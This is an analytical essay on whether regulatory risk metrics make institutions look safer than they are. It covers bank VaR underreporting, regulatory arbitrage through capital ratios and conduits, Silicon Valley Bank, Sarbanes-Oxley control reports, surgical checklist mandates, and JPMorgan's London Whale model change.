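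Suppose a bank has five VaR models, each right on average, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 15%. If the bank always uses the model that gives the lowest figure, its VaR will be about 17% too low on average. This can happen without anyone falsifying a figure, even if each model could pass a fair review.

If the bank has seen all five results, this is still underreporting, because together they support a higher figure than the one it reports. But the bank might never have run the other four. Its staff might have stopped looking for faults once a model gave a figure they liked. They could then sincerely believe that figure, and an investigator would find no proof that they knew it was too low.

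Regulators can respond to understated risk without proving that it was deliberate. Begley and colleagues suggest comparing each bank's exceptions with the average for all banks in the same quarter, because a shock that surprises everyone raises the average too. They also suggest linking penalties to how scarce capital is, since a fixed penalty deters least when a bank most needs to save capital. Supervisors could instead write the models themselves, but Behn and colleagues doubt this would solve the problem, because banks would adapt to those models too.

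Internal records can sometimes show what a bank's staff knew, as they did after JPMorgan changed one of its VaR models in 2012, but outside researchers rarely see them.

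## Does exposure move to what the metric does not capture?

Researchers have examined loan files, bond holdings and share prices, and several have found exposure moving to risks that capital ratios leave out. It is harder to show that the ratios caused the move. A bank may buy risky assets because they offer high returns or because it expects a government rescue, and it might have bought them under any rule.

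### Safer ratios after a bailout

In October 2008 the US government offered to buy shares in banks to steady them during the financial crisis. It eventually invested $205bn in 707 institutions. Duchin and Sosyura's *Safer ratios, riskier portfolios* (2014) found that banks that received this aid then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities. Their capital ratios improved, but their share prices became more volatile and their risk of default rose.

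The study's working version, Duchin and Sosyura (2012), covers 416 listed banks that applied for aid, leaving out 17 of the largest. Regulators approved 329 of them. The researchers compared approved banks with rejected ones, before and after the decision. American lenders must report both accepted and rejected mortgage applications, so the researchers could also compare how different banks treated applicants from the same neighbourhood.

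Compared with rejected banks, approved banks raised their acceptance rate by 4.9 percentage points for applicants who wanted to borrow a large multiple of their income. They did not lend more overall. They also increased their holdings of riskier securities by 6.8% and cut their holdings of safer ones by 11.2%, relative to rejected banks.

The ratio reflected little of this change because most of it happened within a single regulatory class. Duchin and Sosyura note that the rules gave every mortgage a risk weight of 50%. A $200,000 mortgage therefore needed $8,000 of capital whether the household earned $200,000 a year or $60,000. Despite the new capital, approved banks' estimated default risk rose by 21.4% relative to that of rejected banks.

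This looks like risk displacement, but the study does not test whether the ratio caused it. Approved and rejected banks had the same risk weights before and after the programme. They differed in the government's decision, so the study measures the effect of that decision.

Fifty-one banks that regulators had approved for the programme declined the money and still increased their risk about as much as the banks that accepted it. They had received no new capital and were not bound by the programme's conditions, but their approval was a sign that the government considered them worth saving. Duchin and Sosyura conclude that the prospect of another rescue probably encouraged the risk-taking.

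The ratio may still have influenced which risks the banks chose. The shift was stronger at banks with little capital, which had the most reason to look for risks that didn't require more capital. But those banks also had the most to gain from a future rescue, so the result fits both explanations. Distinguishing between them would require comparing similar banks that faced different risk weights on the same mortgages.

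Regulators did not pick banks at random either. To account for this, the researchers used the fact that a bank was more likely to be approved if its headquarters was in the district of a member of Congress on one of two key finance subcommittees. The results held, but this check assumes that such a connection affected a bank's risk-taking only through the approval.

### Guarantees that needed almost no capital

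Before the crisis, the capital rules treated two nearly identical promises very differently. This led to the creation of off-balance-sheet companies called conduits, which Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013) studied in *Securitization without risk transfer*.

A conduit bought loans and securities that typically lasted three to five years. It paid for them by selling commercial paper, a form of debt that usually fell due within 30 days, so it had to keep selling new paper to repay the old. The buyers were mostly money market funds, which wanted safety, so the bank behind the conduit promised to repay them if the conduit could not.

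The bank's capital requirement depended on how it worded the promise. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to pay no matter what happened to the conduit's assets, and US regulators required as much capital as if the bank owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to pay only if the assets were not in default. Regulators treated this as protection against a temporary shortage of buyers, and at first required no capital for it.

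Banks then defined default so that it would almost never occur before investors were repaid. The definition might require a credit-rating agency to downgrade the assets below investment grade, or missed payments to pass a set level. Both happen slowly, so investors whose paper fell due within weeks could be repaid first. The liquidity guarantee therefore covered nearly the same losses as the credit guarantee.

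| Guarantee | When the bank had to repay investors | Share of conduits' paper, January 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | Always | 13% |
| Liquidity | Unless the assets were in default | 61% |
| Extendible notes | As above, but the conduit could first delay repayment, usually by up to 60 days | 19% |
| Structured investment vehicle | As for liquidity, but the vehicle also issued longer-term debt with no guarantee | 7% |

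From 2004, US regulators required a tenth as much capital for a liquidity guarantee as for a loan on the bank's own books. For $100m of ordinary company loans, a bank needed $8m of capital if it kept them on its books and $0.8m if it put them in a conduit and guaranteed the conduit's liquidity. Conduits' outstanding commercial paper grew from $650bn in January 2004 to $1.3tn in July 2007. At the start of 2007, Citigroup's conduits had $93bn of paper outstanding, slightly more than the bank's core capital, and those of the Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69bn, more than twice its core capital.

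There is unusually strong evidence that the rule mattered. Growth in conduit paper stalled in 2001, when regulators began to consider a higher capital charge after the collapse of Enron, and resumed after they decided against a large increase. Spain and Portugal did not allow the reduced charge, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among large American and European banks, those with less equity relative to their size issued more paper with liquidity guarantees, the only kind of guarantee that combined nearly full protection for investors with a very low capital charge. They did not issue more paper with other kinds of guarantee.

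The arrangement collapsed after 9 August 2007, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that held mortgage securities. Within a day, the interest rate on conduits' overnight paper rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points above the main US short-term rate. Investors refused to renew their loans, which cut the outstanding paper to $833bn by December. Yet only 2.5% of the paper defaulted, and every investor with a liquidity guarantee got their money back. The banks bore most of the losses, which Acharya and colleagues estimate at $68bn to $204bn, assuming the assets lost 5% to 15% of their value.

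The study cannot show how many of these assets banks would have bought if they had needed the full amount of capital. Mortgage lending was booming anyway. Even if banks had bought all of them, they would have had far more capital behind the guarantees when investors left.

### Government bonds with a weight of zero

European rules also require no capital for some risks. A bank in the European Union can assign a risk weight of 0% to bonds that a member government issues in its own currency. By 2010, investors were demanding much higher interest from Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain than from Germany. A bank could borrow cheaply for a few months, buy Spanish bonds and keep the difference in interest, without holding any capital against the risk that Spain would fail to pay.

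Investors call this a carry trade. Acharya and Steffen (2015) argue in *The “greatest” carry trade ever?* that it explains much of the risk that eurozone banks ran between 2007 and 2013. Supervisors published banks' bond holdings for only five dates. Between two of them, March and December 2010, banks outside Spain increased their holdings of Spanish government bonds by 65% and Spanish banks increased theirs by 23%, according to a draft of the study (Acharya and Steffen, 2014). The extra interest on these bonds was rising over that period.

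The researchers used share prices to estimate exposure between those dates. If a bank's shares regularly fall when Italian bonds fall, the bank probably owns Italian bonds or something closely tied to them. By this measure, exposure was highest at large banks and at those with low capital ratios and high risk-weighted assets. Such banks gain most from an investment that needs no capital.

Banks may also have had other motives for buying government bonds. If Italy defaulted, a weak Italian bank would probably fail whatever it owned, so its shareholders had little to lose if it bought Italian bonds. Governments that needed to borrow could also press their own banks to lend. Acharya and Steffen find signs of both motives, especially at banks that governments had rescued. But neither easily explains why banks in EU countries outside the euro also had significant exposure. The European Central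 Bank added a further incentive in late 2011 and early 2012 by lending banks €1tn for three years, initially at 1%, and Italian and Spanish banks bought many more of their own governments' bonds. Funcas' *Unintended Consequences of ECB Liquidity* reports that later studies found weakly capitalised banks were the most likely to use central bank money in this way.

Acharya and Steffen also checked American banks and found no significant exposure. They attribute this partly to the capital that US banks had to hold against such bonds. The comparison is weak because American banks had also rebuilt more of their capital after 2008 and could not borrow against the bonds as easily from their central bank. For most of those years, the general US rules also gave a zero weight to the bonds of most rich countries' governments.

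*How Banks Respond to Distress* (Mink, Ramcharan and van Lelyveld, 2020) tracks the bond holdings of each EU country's banks from 2014 to 2017. When the banks' ratio of core capital to risk-weighted assets fell by one percentage point, they increased their holdings of higher-yielding bonds from their own government by 0.40 percentage points. These purchases raised their income without lowering the ratio any further.

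Mink and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the leverage ratio, which European regulators did not yet enforce. A fall in this ratio did not lead to similar purchases, although it should have if banks had simply been reacting to their poor health. This suggests that banks were responding to the ratio that regulators enforced.

The two ratios measure slightly different problems, however. A bank that chooses riskier loans lowers its risk-weighted ratio but not its leverage ratio, so some of the falls may reflect the bank's existing appetite for risk. The zero weight also cannot fully explain which bonds banks bought, since it applied to every EU government's bonds and banks mainly bought their own government's. Mink and colleagues think capital rules and gambling by weak banks worked together.

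### When a ratio treats all assets alike

Critics of the leverage ratio, which ignores risk weights, have long predicted that it would lead banks to buy riskier assets. *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage* (Choi, Holcomb and Morgan, 2018) tested this prediction on a US leverage rule that regulators finalized in September 2014.

The leverage rule covered only the largest banks. Choi and colleagues compared 15 of them with the next 18 in size, which were subject to most of the same post-crisis reforms but not to this rule. At the end of 2013, all 15 comfortably met the risk-based requirement, but six were below the leverage ratio they would eventually need. The leverage rule was therefore the tighter constraint for many of them.

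Confidential reports of every security that each bank held show that, from 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by 0.43 percentage points relative to the other banks'. The covered banks closest to the leverage-ratio limit increased their holdings of a given high-yielding security by about 8%, while those with more room showed no clear change. The banks closest to the limit were therefore adding risky securities, not just selling safe ones, and they began more than three years before the rule took effect in 2018.

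This study tests the metric more directly than the study of government aid does, because the rule applied to only one of the two groups of banks. Its main weakness is that the rule selected banks by size, so anything else that affected only the largest banks after 2014 could produce the same pattern. The average yield also rose about as much at covered banks with room to spare under the rule as at those without. A supporting result, an increase in the risk weights of the covered banks' securities, disappeared once the researchers allowed the effect of size to change in 2014.

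The rule also made the banks raise capital, so they did not simply replace one risk with another. At the tightest banks, core capital rose by 1.26 percentage points of total assets relative to the comparison group. If securities make up a fifth of a bank's assets, they would have to lose an extra 6.3% of their value to use up that additional capital.

Choi and colleagues found mixed results across five measures of overall bank risk. Relative to the other banks, the covered banks saw a rise in the cost of insuring their debt against default and in the chance of a share-price collapse implied by option prices. Two measures of share volatility and one based on the banks' accounts showed no clear change for the group, though one of the volatility measures fell at the tightest banks. The researchers conclude that overall risk did not increase, but that the rule does not seem to have made the banks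 safer.

Banks moved some of their exposure to risks the rule left out, and the extra capital it required was roughly enough to make up for this. The result is disappointing for supporters of simple metrics, because the added securities risk may have offset much of the benefit of that capital. But it is stronger evidence against the strong version of the displacement argument, which holds that regulating one risk leaves a bank more dangerous overall.

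Two other studies that Choi and colleagues discuss count against the strong version. Frederick Furlong compared 24 American banks that fell short of the first national leverage rule in 1981 with 75 that already met it. He found no sign that the 24 had taken more risk by 1986. More recently, Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang found that European banks responded to a leverage requirement by moving into riskier assets, but did not become riskier overall.

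### Interest rates and the capital ratio

The risk that mattered most in 2022 was rising interest rates, which capital ratios had always largely left out. Risk weights for loans and bonds mainly reflect the chance of default. A US government bond has a weight of 0% whether it lasts three months or 30 years, and a mortgage bond backed by the federal housing agencies usually has a weight of 20%. Such bonds are very unlikely to default, but their market value falls when interest rates rise, because new bonds pay more. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5% a year is worth about 76% of its face value if market rates rise to 4.5%.

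The VaR-based rules count this kind of loss, but only for securities that a bank trades. Banks hold most of their bonds outside their trading books. The Basel Committee considered a standard capital charge for interest-rate risk on these other assets, but in 2016 decided to leave the matter to each bank's supervisor. A formula would have needed an assumption about how long depositors leave their money in the bank, which varies greatly between banks.

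Accounting rules also hid some of the losses. If an American bank labels a bond "available for sale", its balance sheet shows the market price. If it labels the bond "held to maturity", the balance sheet still shows roughly what the bank paid. This is reasonable as long as the bank can wait, since the borrower will eventually repay in full. All but the very largest US banks could also leave unrealised losses on available-for-sale bonds out of their regulatory capital. A bank with $100m of the ten-year bonds described above could therefore lose $24m of market value with no change in its capital ratio under either label.

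The US central bank raised its main interest rate from near zero to about 4.5% in the year from March 2022. Granja, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Book Value Risk Management of Banks*, found that banks hedged only about 6% of the banking system's assets with derivatives that gain value when rates rise. Instead, banks reclassified about $1tn of securities as held to maturity. The banks most vulnerable to losses and withdrawals were more likely to reclassify, and they also reduced their existing hedges.

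Reclassifying a bond changes what the accounts show but not how risky the bond is, so it is not in itself risk displacement. Dropping a hedge, however, does add exposure. For the largest banks, reclassification protected the regulatory ratio from further falls in bond prices. Most other banks could already ignore those losses in the ratio, so they were presumably trying to protect the equity figure that investors and depositors see.

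### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and the funds that invest in them. Its deposits roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as investment in the industry surged, and it put much of the cash into long-term mortgage and government bonds. More than 90% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so customers had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

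The parent company's accounts for the end of 2022 show $91bn of held-to-maturity bonds with a market value of $76bn. The unrealized loss of $15bn was almost as large as the company's equity of $16bn. The company's main capital ratio was still about 12%, well above the required 7%.

The bank did measure this risk. Like most banks, it estimated how a rise in interest rates would change the value of its assets minus its deposits. Deposits are included because those paying a low interest rate are worth more to the bank when other funding becomes expensive. The longer the bank assumes deposits will stay, the more this gain offsets the loss on its bonds.

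Suppose a bank has $100bn of assets and $90bn of deposits, and tests a rise of two percentage points in interest rates. If its assets last four years on average, they lose about 8% of their value, or $8bn. The result then depends on the assumed life of the deposits:

| Assumed average life of deposits | Loss on assets | Gain on deposits | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $8bn | $3.6bn | $4.4bn |
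| Three years | $8bn | $5.4bn | $2.6bn |

One extra year cuts the estimated loss by about two-fifths, although the bank has the same bonds and the same customers.

After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision and found that the bank had repeatedly exceeded its internal limits on interest-rate risk since 2017. In April 2022, the bank lowered its measured risk by assuming that its deposits would stay longer. The Federal Reserve considered this assumption poorly supported because the deposits were so recent and rising rates give customers a reason to move their money. The bank also removed hedges against rising rates because its managers were more concerned about protecting profits if rates fell.

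On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had sold $21bn of bonds at a loss of $1.8bn and needed to raise new capital. Within hours, customers began to withdraw deposits that the bank had modelled as staying for years. They withdrew more than $40bn the next day and asked for about $100bn more on 10 March, when California's banking regulator closed the bank.

The capital ratio clearly did not capture the risk that brought the bank down, but there is less evidence that it caused the bank to take that risk. The risk weights gave managers no reason to prefer short bonds, and long ones yielded more, which is how displacement would begin. However, other banks had the same weights and bought fewer long bonds, and few had so many new deposits to invest. The change to the model is closer to underreporting, except that it helped the bank meet its own limit rather than a legal one.

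The Federal Reserve mainly blamed Silicon Valley Bank's managers and directors, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. It also criticised looser rules for banks of this size, which had lowered the bank's capital and liquidity requirements. According to regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), the review concluded that stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient, but might not have saved it.

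## What happened when control sign-offs and checklists became compulsory

Two weeks before Silicon Valley Bank failed, the accounting firm KPMG approved the 2022 accounts of the bank's parent company and the company's controls over financial reporting. Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act concerns only whether a company's controls make its accounts reliable, so KPMG did not have to judge whether the bank was safe. The accounts did disclose the unrealised loss on the bank's bonds.

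Although a control sign-off has no formula to exploit, unlike a bank's risk weight, managers who face closer checks on their accounts can still make profits look better in ways the checks do not cover, or fail to disclose controls they know are weak.

### What managers and auditors must sign

Section 404(a) covers the managers' yearly assessment of their company's controls, and section 404(b) covers an assessment by the outside auditor, who must base it on tests of those controls. A typical control is a rule that the person who approves a payment cannot also record it in the accounts.

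A material weakness exists if there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or catch a material misstatement in time. A misstatement is material if it is large enough to matter to investors. The test is how large an error could have been, as Paul Munter, then chief accountant of the SEC, the US securities regulator, stressed in *The Importance of a Comprehensive Risk Assessment by Auditors and Management* (2023). Suppose a $10m error would be material for a company, and an auditor finds a $1m error that happened because nobody checked a set of invoices. If the same lapse affected $200m of sales, the weakness may be material even though the error was not.

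Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes companies disclose weaknesses in their controls but does not force them to fix those weaknesses. Coates and Srinivasan (2014) point out in *SOX after Ten Years* that it relies on investors and the threat of lawsuits to get them fixed.

Congress and the SEC have exempted many smaller and newer companies from the requirement that an auditor attest to their internal controls. The GAO, Congress's audit office, lists the current thresholds in *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025). Some depend on public float, which is the market value of the shares that outside investors hold.

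| Public float | Annual revenue | Auditor's report on controls |
|---|---|---|
| Under $75m | Any | Exempt |
| $75m to $700m | Under $100m | Exempt |
| $75m to $700m | $100m or more | Required |
| $700m or more | Any | Required |
| Any, for up to five years as an "emerging growth company" | Under $1.235bn | Exempt |

### From accounting estimates to business decisions

A company's profit depends partly on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. Accountants call the gap between profit and cash received "accruals". A manager can raise this year's profit by making the estimates more optimistic, or by changing what the company does. For example, suppose a factory has fixed costs of $10m and sells a million units a year. If it makes exactly a million, each unit is assigned $10 of fixed cost. If it makes 1.25 million, each is assigned $8, so the cost of the units sold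 falls by $2m and profit rises by $2m. The other $2m of fixed cost is counted in the value of the 250,000 unsold units.

An auditor can challenge an optimistic estimate but has little standing to object to a production plan or a smaller advertising budget. If the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made estimates riskier to manipulate, managers might have switched to manipulating earnings through business decisions, which can do the company more harm.

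Cohen, Dey and Lys (2007), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for this switch in 87,217 annual reports from 8,157 non-financial companies between 1987 and 2005. To measure manipulated estimates, they first worked out what accruals would be normal for each industry in each year:

accruals / assets = *k*₁ × (1 / assets) + *k*₂ × (change in revenue / assets) + *k*₃ × (property and equipment / assets) + unexplained part

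They measured manipulation as the unexplained part, after adjusting for sales on credit. They ignored whether it was positive or negative, because profit that a company brings forward one year usually reverses the next. They used similar equations to estimate normal levels of production costs, cash flow, and spending on items such as research and advertising, and treated departures from those levels as signs that managers had changed the business itself.

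Manipulation through accruals rose until the accounting scandals of 2000 and 2001, then fell after the act passed in 2002. Production costs became unusually high and discretionary spending unusually low, as expected from a switch to manipulating real operations. Cash flow also became unusually high, which is harder to interpret because cutting advertising saves cash but overproducing uses it.

The most persuasive test covered companies that had only just met a target, because these are the most likely to have manipulated their results. They had barely avoided a loss, barely matched the previous year's profit, or beaten analysts' forecasts by no more than a cent a share. After 2002, companies in all three groups relied less on accruals and more on business decisions than similar companies had before. The study cites a survey in which 80% of executives said they would cut spending on things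 like research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target.

This looks like risk displacement, but the evidence that the law caused it is thin. The study has no comparison group of companies that were not subject to the act. Enron's collapse and the prosecutions that followed would have frightened managers and auditors even without the act, and Cohen and colleagues do not attribute the change to the law alone. Their combined measure of real manipulation was already above trend in 2000 and 2001. Section 404 is an especially doubtful cause, because it took effect only in November 2004, when most of the "after" period was over. Other parts of the act, such as the requirement that chief executives personally certify the accounts, applied sooner.

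Later researchers have disagreed even about the pattern. *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?* (Pincus, Wu and Hwang, 2020) supported many of the original conclusions, but found that the two trends depended on some choices of method and that companies substituted one kind of manipulation for the other less after the act than before. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* reports that both kinds fell at first and only accrual manipulation later returned to its old level. If that is right, the law's benefit faded, but the law did not push managers into worse behaviour.

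### How often companies gave a warning

There is firmer evidence that many companies fail to report weak controls. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) studied companies that had to restate (correct) past accounts and that turned out to have had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% had disclosed a material weakness at the time. The rest, and their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective.

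Some of these companies may have honestly missed the problem. But companies were more likely to stay silent if they needed to raise money or paid their auditors larger fees for other services, which suggests that incentives played a part. They were more likely to disclose the problem if their auditor had done more work or if they had recently changed their auditor or managers.

Rice and Weber later worked with Biyu Wu on what happened to companies after they restated. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* (2015), their sample contained 659 companies, of which 134 had reported a material weakness beforehand. Another 314 admitted one only when they restated. The companies that had given a warning fared worse:

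| Consequence after a restatement | How much more likely if the company had warned investors |
|---|---|
| SEC enforcement action | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| Departure of top managers | 15–26% |
| Change of auditor | 6–9% |

The comparison controls for the size of the misstatement and investors' reaction to it. The researchers' explanation is that a manager who has disclosed a weakness cannot later claim ignorance of it. A manager therefore does better by staying silent or not looking very hard. The manager's position is similar to that of a bank that stops looking for faults once its model gives a convenient figure.

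More recent results are similar. GAO cites a 2023 study which found that auditors had criticised the controls of 34% of restating companies before the errors became public. *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (Cunningham, 2025), a corporate governance scholar's testimony to Congress, cites industry figures based on a stricter test. In any given year from 2013 to 2022, only 8–26% of the control reports that preceded a major restatement had mentioned any of the accounting issues behind it.

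All these studies begin with companies whose accounts were wrong, so they cannot show how much a reader learns from a report on controls. For a rough estimate, suppose 25 of 1,000 companies will have to restate their accounts, close to the annual rate the SEC found for smaller companies in 2014–2016. Suppose also that eight of the 25 disclose a weakness first, and that 5% of the other 975 disclose one.

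| Report on controls | Companies | Later restate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness disclosed | 57 | 8 | 14% |
| Controls effective | 943 | 17 | 1.8% |

On these assumptions, a disclosed weakness is a valuable warning because it raises the estimated chance of a restatement almost eightfold. A clean report provides very little information, since it lowers that chance only from 2.5% to 1.8%, and an investor who finds it very reassuring is falsely assured.

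### Is the auditor's report worth its cost?

The exemptions allow a better test of the auditor's role than comparing the years before and after 2002. Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, used the fact that American companies with a public float under $75m could delay complying with section 404. A company with a float of $74m is much like one with $76m, so any difference between them is probably due to the rule. Iliev found that compliance made reported earnings more cautious, as Congress had intended. Compliance was also expensive and, on balance, reduced the market value of small companies.

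Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated what happened when small companies did without the auditor's report. From 2007 to 2014, the exemption saved them $388m in audit fees. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective and didn't fix the faults, which lowered their operating performance by an estimated $719m, almost twice what the exemption saved. Their shares also lost a total of $935m in value later than they should have. That delay transferred money from investors who bought the overpriced shares to those who sold them, so the $935m is not a loss to the economy as a whole.

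A third study found no such benefit from auditing. Jenny McCallen and colleagues, who summarised their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog in 2019, looked at companies with floats of $25m to $125m from 2004 to 2015. Those that needed the auditor's report paid about 50% more in audit fees and had about 25% higher administrative costs. Their accounts were no more reliable than those of exempt companies, and the weaknesses they disclosed were no better at predicting restatements.

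The studies measured different things, which may explain part of the disagreement. Ge and colleagues studied how companies performed after hiding a weakness, while McCallen and colleagues studied the accuracy of accounts near the threshold. Companies can also influence which side of the threshold they fall on. Cunningham notes that some may pay larger dividends or buy back shares to keep their float low, and these companies may differ from others near the threshold in other ways. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the whole act and concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved, but that there was only weak evidence that the act was responsible.

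In May 2026 the SEC proposed exempting far more companies from the auditor's report. Only companies with a float of at least $2bn and five years of public reporting would still need one, according to Mondaq's *SEC's Filer Status Proposal*. About 81% of companies would be exempt, but they account for only 6.5% of the total float. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that this would turn a temporary concession for new companies into the permanent rule for most. A&O Shearman expects final rules in early 2027 (*The SEC's Public Company Agenda*, 2026). The research offers limited guidance on the proposal, because a comparison of companies on either side of $75m is weak evidence about a company worth $1.5bn.

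### Controls that suit the auditor

Munter also complained in the 2023 statement that some managers and auditors looked too narrowly at risks that directly affect financial reporting. When a company suffers a data breach in a system unrelated to its accounts, or breaks its own limit on how much one trading partner can owe it, such managers treat the event as an isolated incident outside section 404. Munter wanted them to look for a common cause, because a company that is careless about its other risks may be careless about its accounts too. The statement expressed the view of the SEC's accounting staff, created no new duties, and did not estimate how common the problem was.

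Cunningham charged more broadly that companies have come to design controls to be easy for auditors to test, whether or not they work well. He cites Power, who describes the same habit in organisations that create records for inspectors. Practitioners told Cunningham that auditors who must document every control have less time to question difficult accounting judgements, the usual cause of restatements. One company director told GAO that auditors' time testing controls had risen from 3,000 hours in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, and that audit fees had more than tripled to about $3m. Officials at the board that oversees US auditors replied that the standard for these audits had not changed since 2007.

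These are recollections from people who bear the costs, and nobody has measured how much scrutiny the paperwork displaced. Cunningham also cites restatements, which peaked at 1,788 in 2006 and still numbered 479 in 2024, as a sign that the law has not made accounts much more accurate. But the number of restatements depends on how many errors companies find as well as how many they make. If auditors had started to look harder, one would expect a surge just after the law took effect. Cunningham himself thinks the act may have been most successful against earnings manipulation, especially in its first years.

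### The surgical checklist, by choice and by order

Hospitals have used much the same surgical checklist both by choice and under a government mandate, which allows a comparison that accounting lacks. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. For example, the team confirms the patient's identity and the site of the operation, and counts the sponges and needles afterwards.

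In 2009, the surgeon Alex Haynes and colleagues reported a trial of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to New Delhi. The hospitals had agreed to take part, and each had a local team to introduce the checklist and train staff. In 2010, Ontario began requiring its hospitals to publish how often they used a surgical checklist. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared results at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist.

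| | Eight volunteer hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Death rate before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Death rate after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complication rate before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complication rate after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Ontario's small fall in deaths could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a reduction of about 20% to an increase of about 3%, so the checklist may have had a useful benefit, but not one close to that in the first trial, where deaths fell by nearly half.

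The difference may have causes other than the mandate. The volunteer trial had no comparison group, and teams may have taken more care because they knew researchers were watching. Much of the improvement came from the four hospitals in poorer countries, where the death rate fell from 2.1% to 1.0%. In the four hospitals in richer countries, it fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals started with a low death rate and probably already did much of what the checklist requires.

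Supporters of the checklist replied that Ontario's surgeons had not really used it. The hospitals themselves reported using it in almost every operation, but a team can tick the boxes without having the conversation. The patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape made this argument in an editorial published with the Ontario study, and added that teams need time and support to learn to use a checklist properly.

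In England, where the health service had also made the checklist compulsory, Sharon Pickering and colleagues watched 294 operations at five hospitals. Teams attempted the check before the incision in 87% of operations, but covered every item in only about 55% of those attempts. They attempted the final check in 9% of operations.

Patients do seem to fare better when staff complete the whole checklist. At a Dutch university hospital, Wilton van Klei and colleagues found in 2012 that the odds of death were less than half their earlier level when staff completed every item, and no better than before when they completed only some. But staff are most likely to skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already in greater danger, so the comparison probably overstates the checklist's benefit.

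If a mandate tends to make staff tick the form without doing the checks, that poor use is an effect of the mandate and not just an excuse for its results. The Ontario data can't show whether this happened, because no similar hospitals there adopted the checklist voluntarily at the same time. South Carolina offers a closer comparison. Haynes and colleagues reported in 2017 that the death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% in 2010 to 2.84% in 2013 at 14 hospitals that had completed a voluntary programme of training and support, while it rose from 3.50% to 3.71% at the state's other hospitals. But the 14 had chosen to join the programme and had completed it, and hospitals that committed might have improved without a checklist.

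## Do the numbers mislead the people who decide?

A risk figure has no effect until someone uses it. The person who receives it may trust it too much, ignore it, have it changed, or use it well. Only excessive trust is false assurance, but the other responses can look much the same from outside. If a bank fails soon after reporting a low VaR, its directors may have believed the figure, never read it, or asked for it to be lowered. To find out which, an investigator needs to know who saw which figure, what else they knew and what they did next.

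Such records are rare. The fullest set concerns JPMorgan, the largest American bank, which lost $6.2bn on credit derivatives in 2012. A US Senate subcommittee obtained the bank's emails, recorded calls and daily risk reports, and published its findings in March 2013, two months after the bank published its own review.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) invested the deposits that the bank had not lent out, then about $350bn. It also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts that work like insurance against companies defaulting on their debts. The bank meant this portfolio to make money when borrowers got into trouble and its loans lost value. Bruno Iksil, one of the CIO's traders in London, took such large positions that rivals called him the London Whale.

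Late in 2011, JP Morgan's management told its Chief Investment Office (CIO) to reduce its risk-weighted assets ahead of new capital rules. The traders estimated that closing enough positions would cost about $500m, so they sold insurance on safer companies instead. This brought in income and was meant to offset the insurance the portfolio had already bought on risky companies. Two such positions may cancel out in a model, but both can lose money at once in the market. The portfolio's net face value grew from $51bn at the end of 2011 to $157bn three months later. The bank's own review blamed this attempt to cut risk-weighted assets while staying profitable, according to *JP Morgan report confirms RWA reduction led to CIO loss*. A mandated metric therefore helped start the trouble, although the limits the traders later broke were the bank's own.

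The CIO had limits on several measures of risk. According to the Senate report, it breached limits and warning levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. Its limit on VaR, the daily loss it expected to exceed on one day in 20, was $95m. In mid-January the CIO exceeded this limit for several days and pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125m. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary limit of $140m. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledges that the bank raised a VaR limit expecting that a new model would soon produce a lower figure.

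JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office switched models at the end of January, and its value-at-risk (VaR) fell from $132m to $66m. Metrick (2019), in *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, presents the switch as a response to the VaR limit breaches.

The new model's author had never built a VaR model before, and staff ran it by copying data by hand between spreadsheets. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of its old and new values instead of their average. For a rise from 100 to 110, dividing by the average (105) gives 9.5%, while dividing by the sum (210) gives 4.8%. The bank's review concluded that the mistake probably halved the measured volatility, and so lowered VaR. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes such errors as very common. JPMorgan found this one in May, after the losses had become public, and went back to the old model.

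Different people saw different numbers in the meantime:

| Who | What they saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Dimon | The January breach, and a forecast that the new model would cut the CIO's VaR by 44%, to $57m | Approved the temporary limit |
| The CIO's head of market risk | In early March, another measure that put the possible loss at $6.3bn | Told a colleague that the results looked like "garbage" |
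| The OCC, the bank's main federal supervisor | Regular reports of the breaches | Did not follow them up |
| Investors | In April, an average VaR of $67m for the first quarter, with no mention of a new model | Learned on 10 May that the old model gave $129m |

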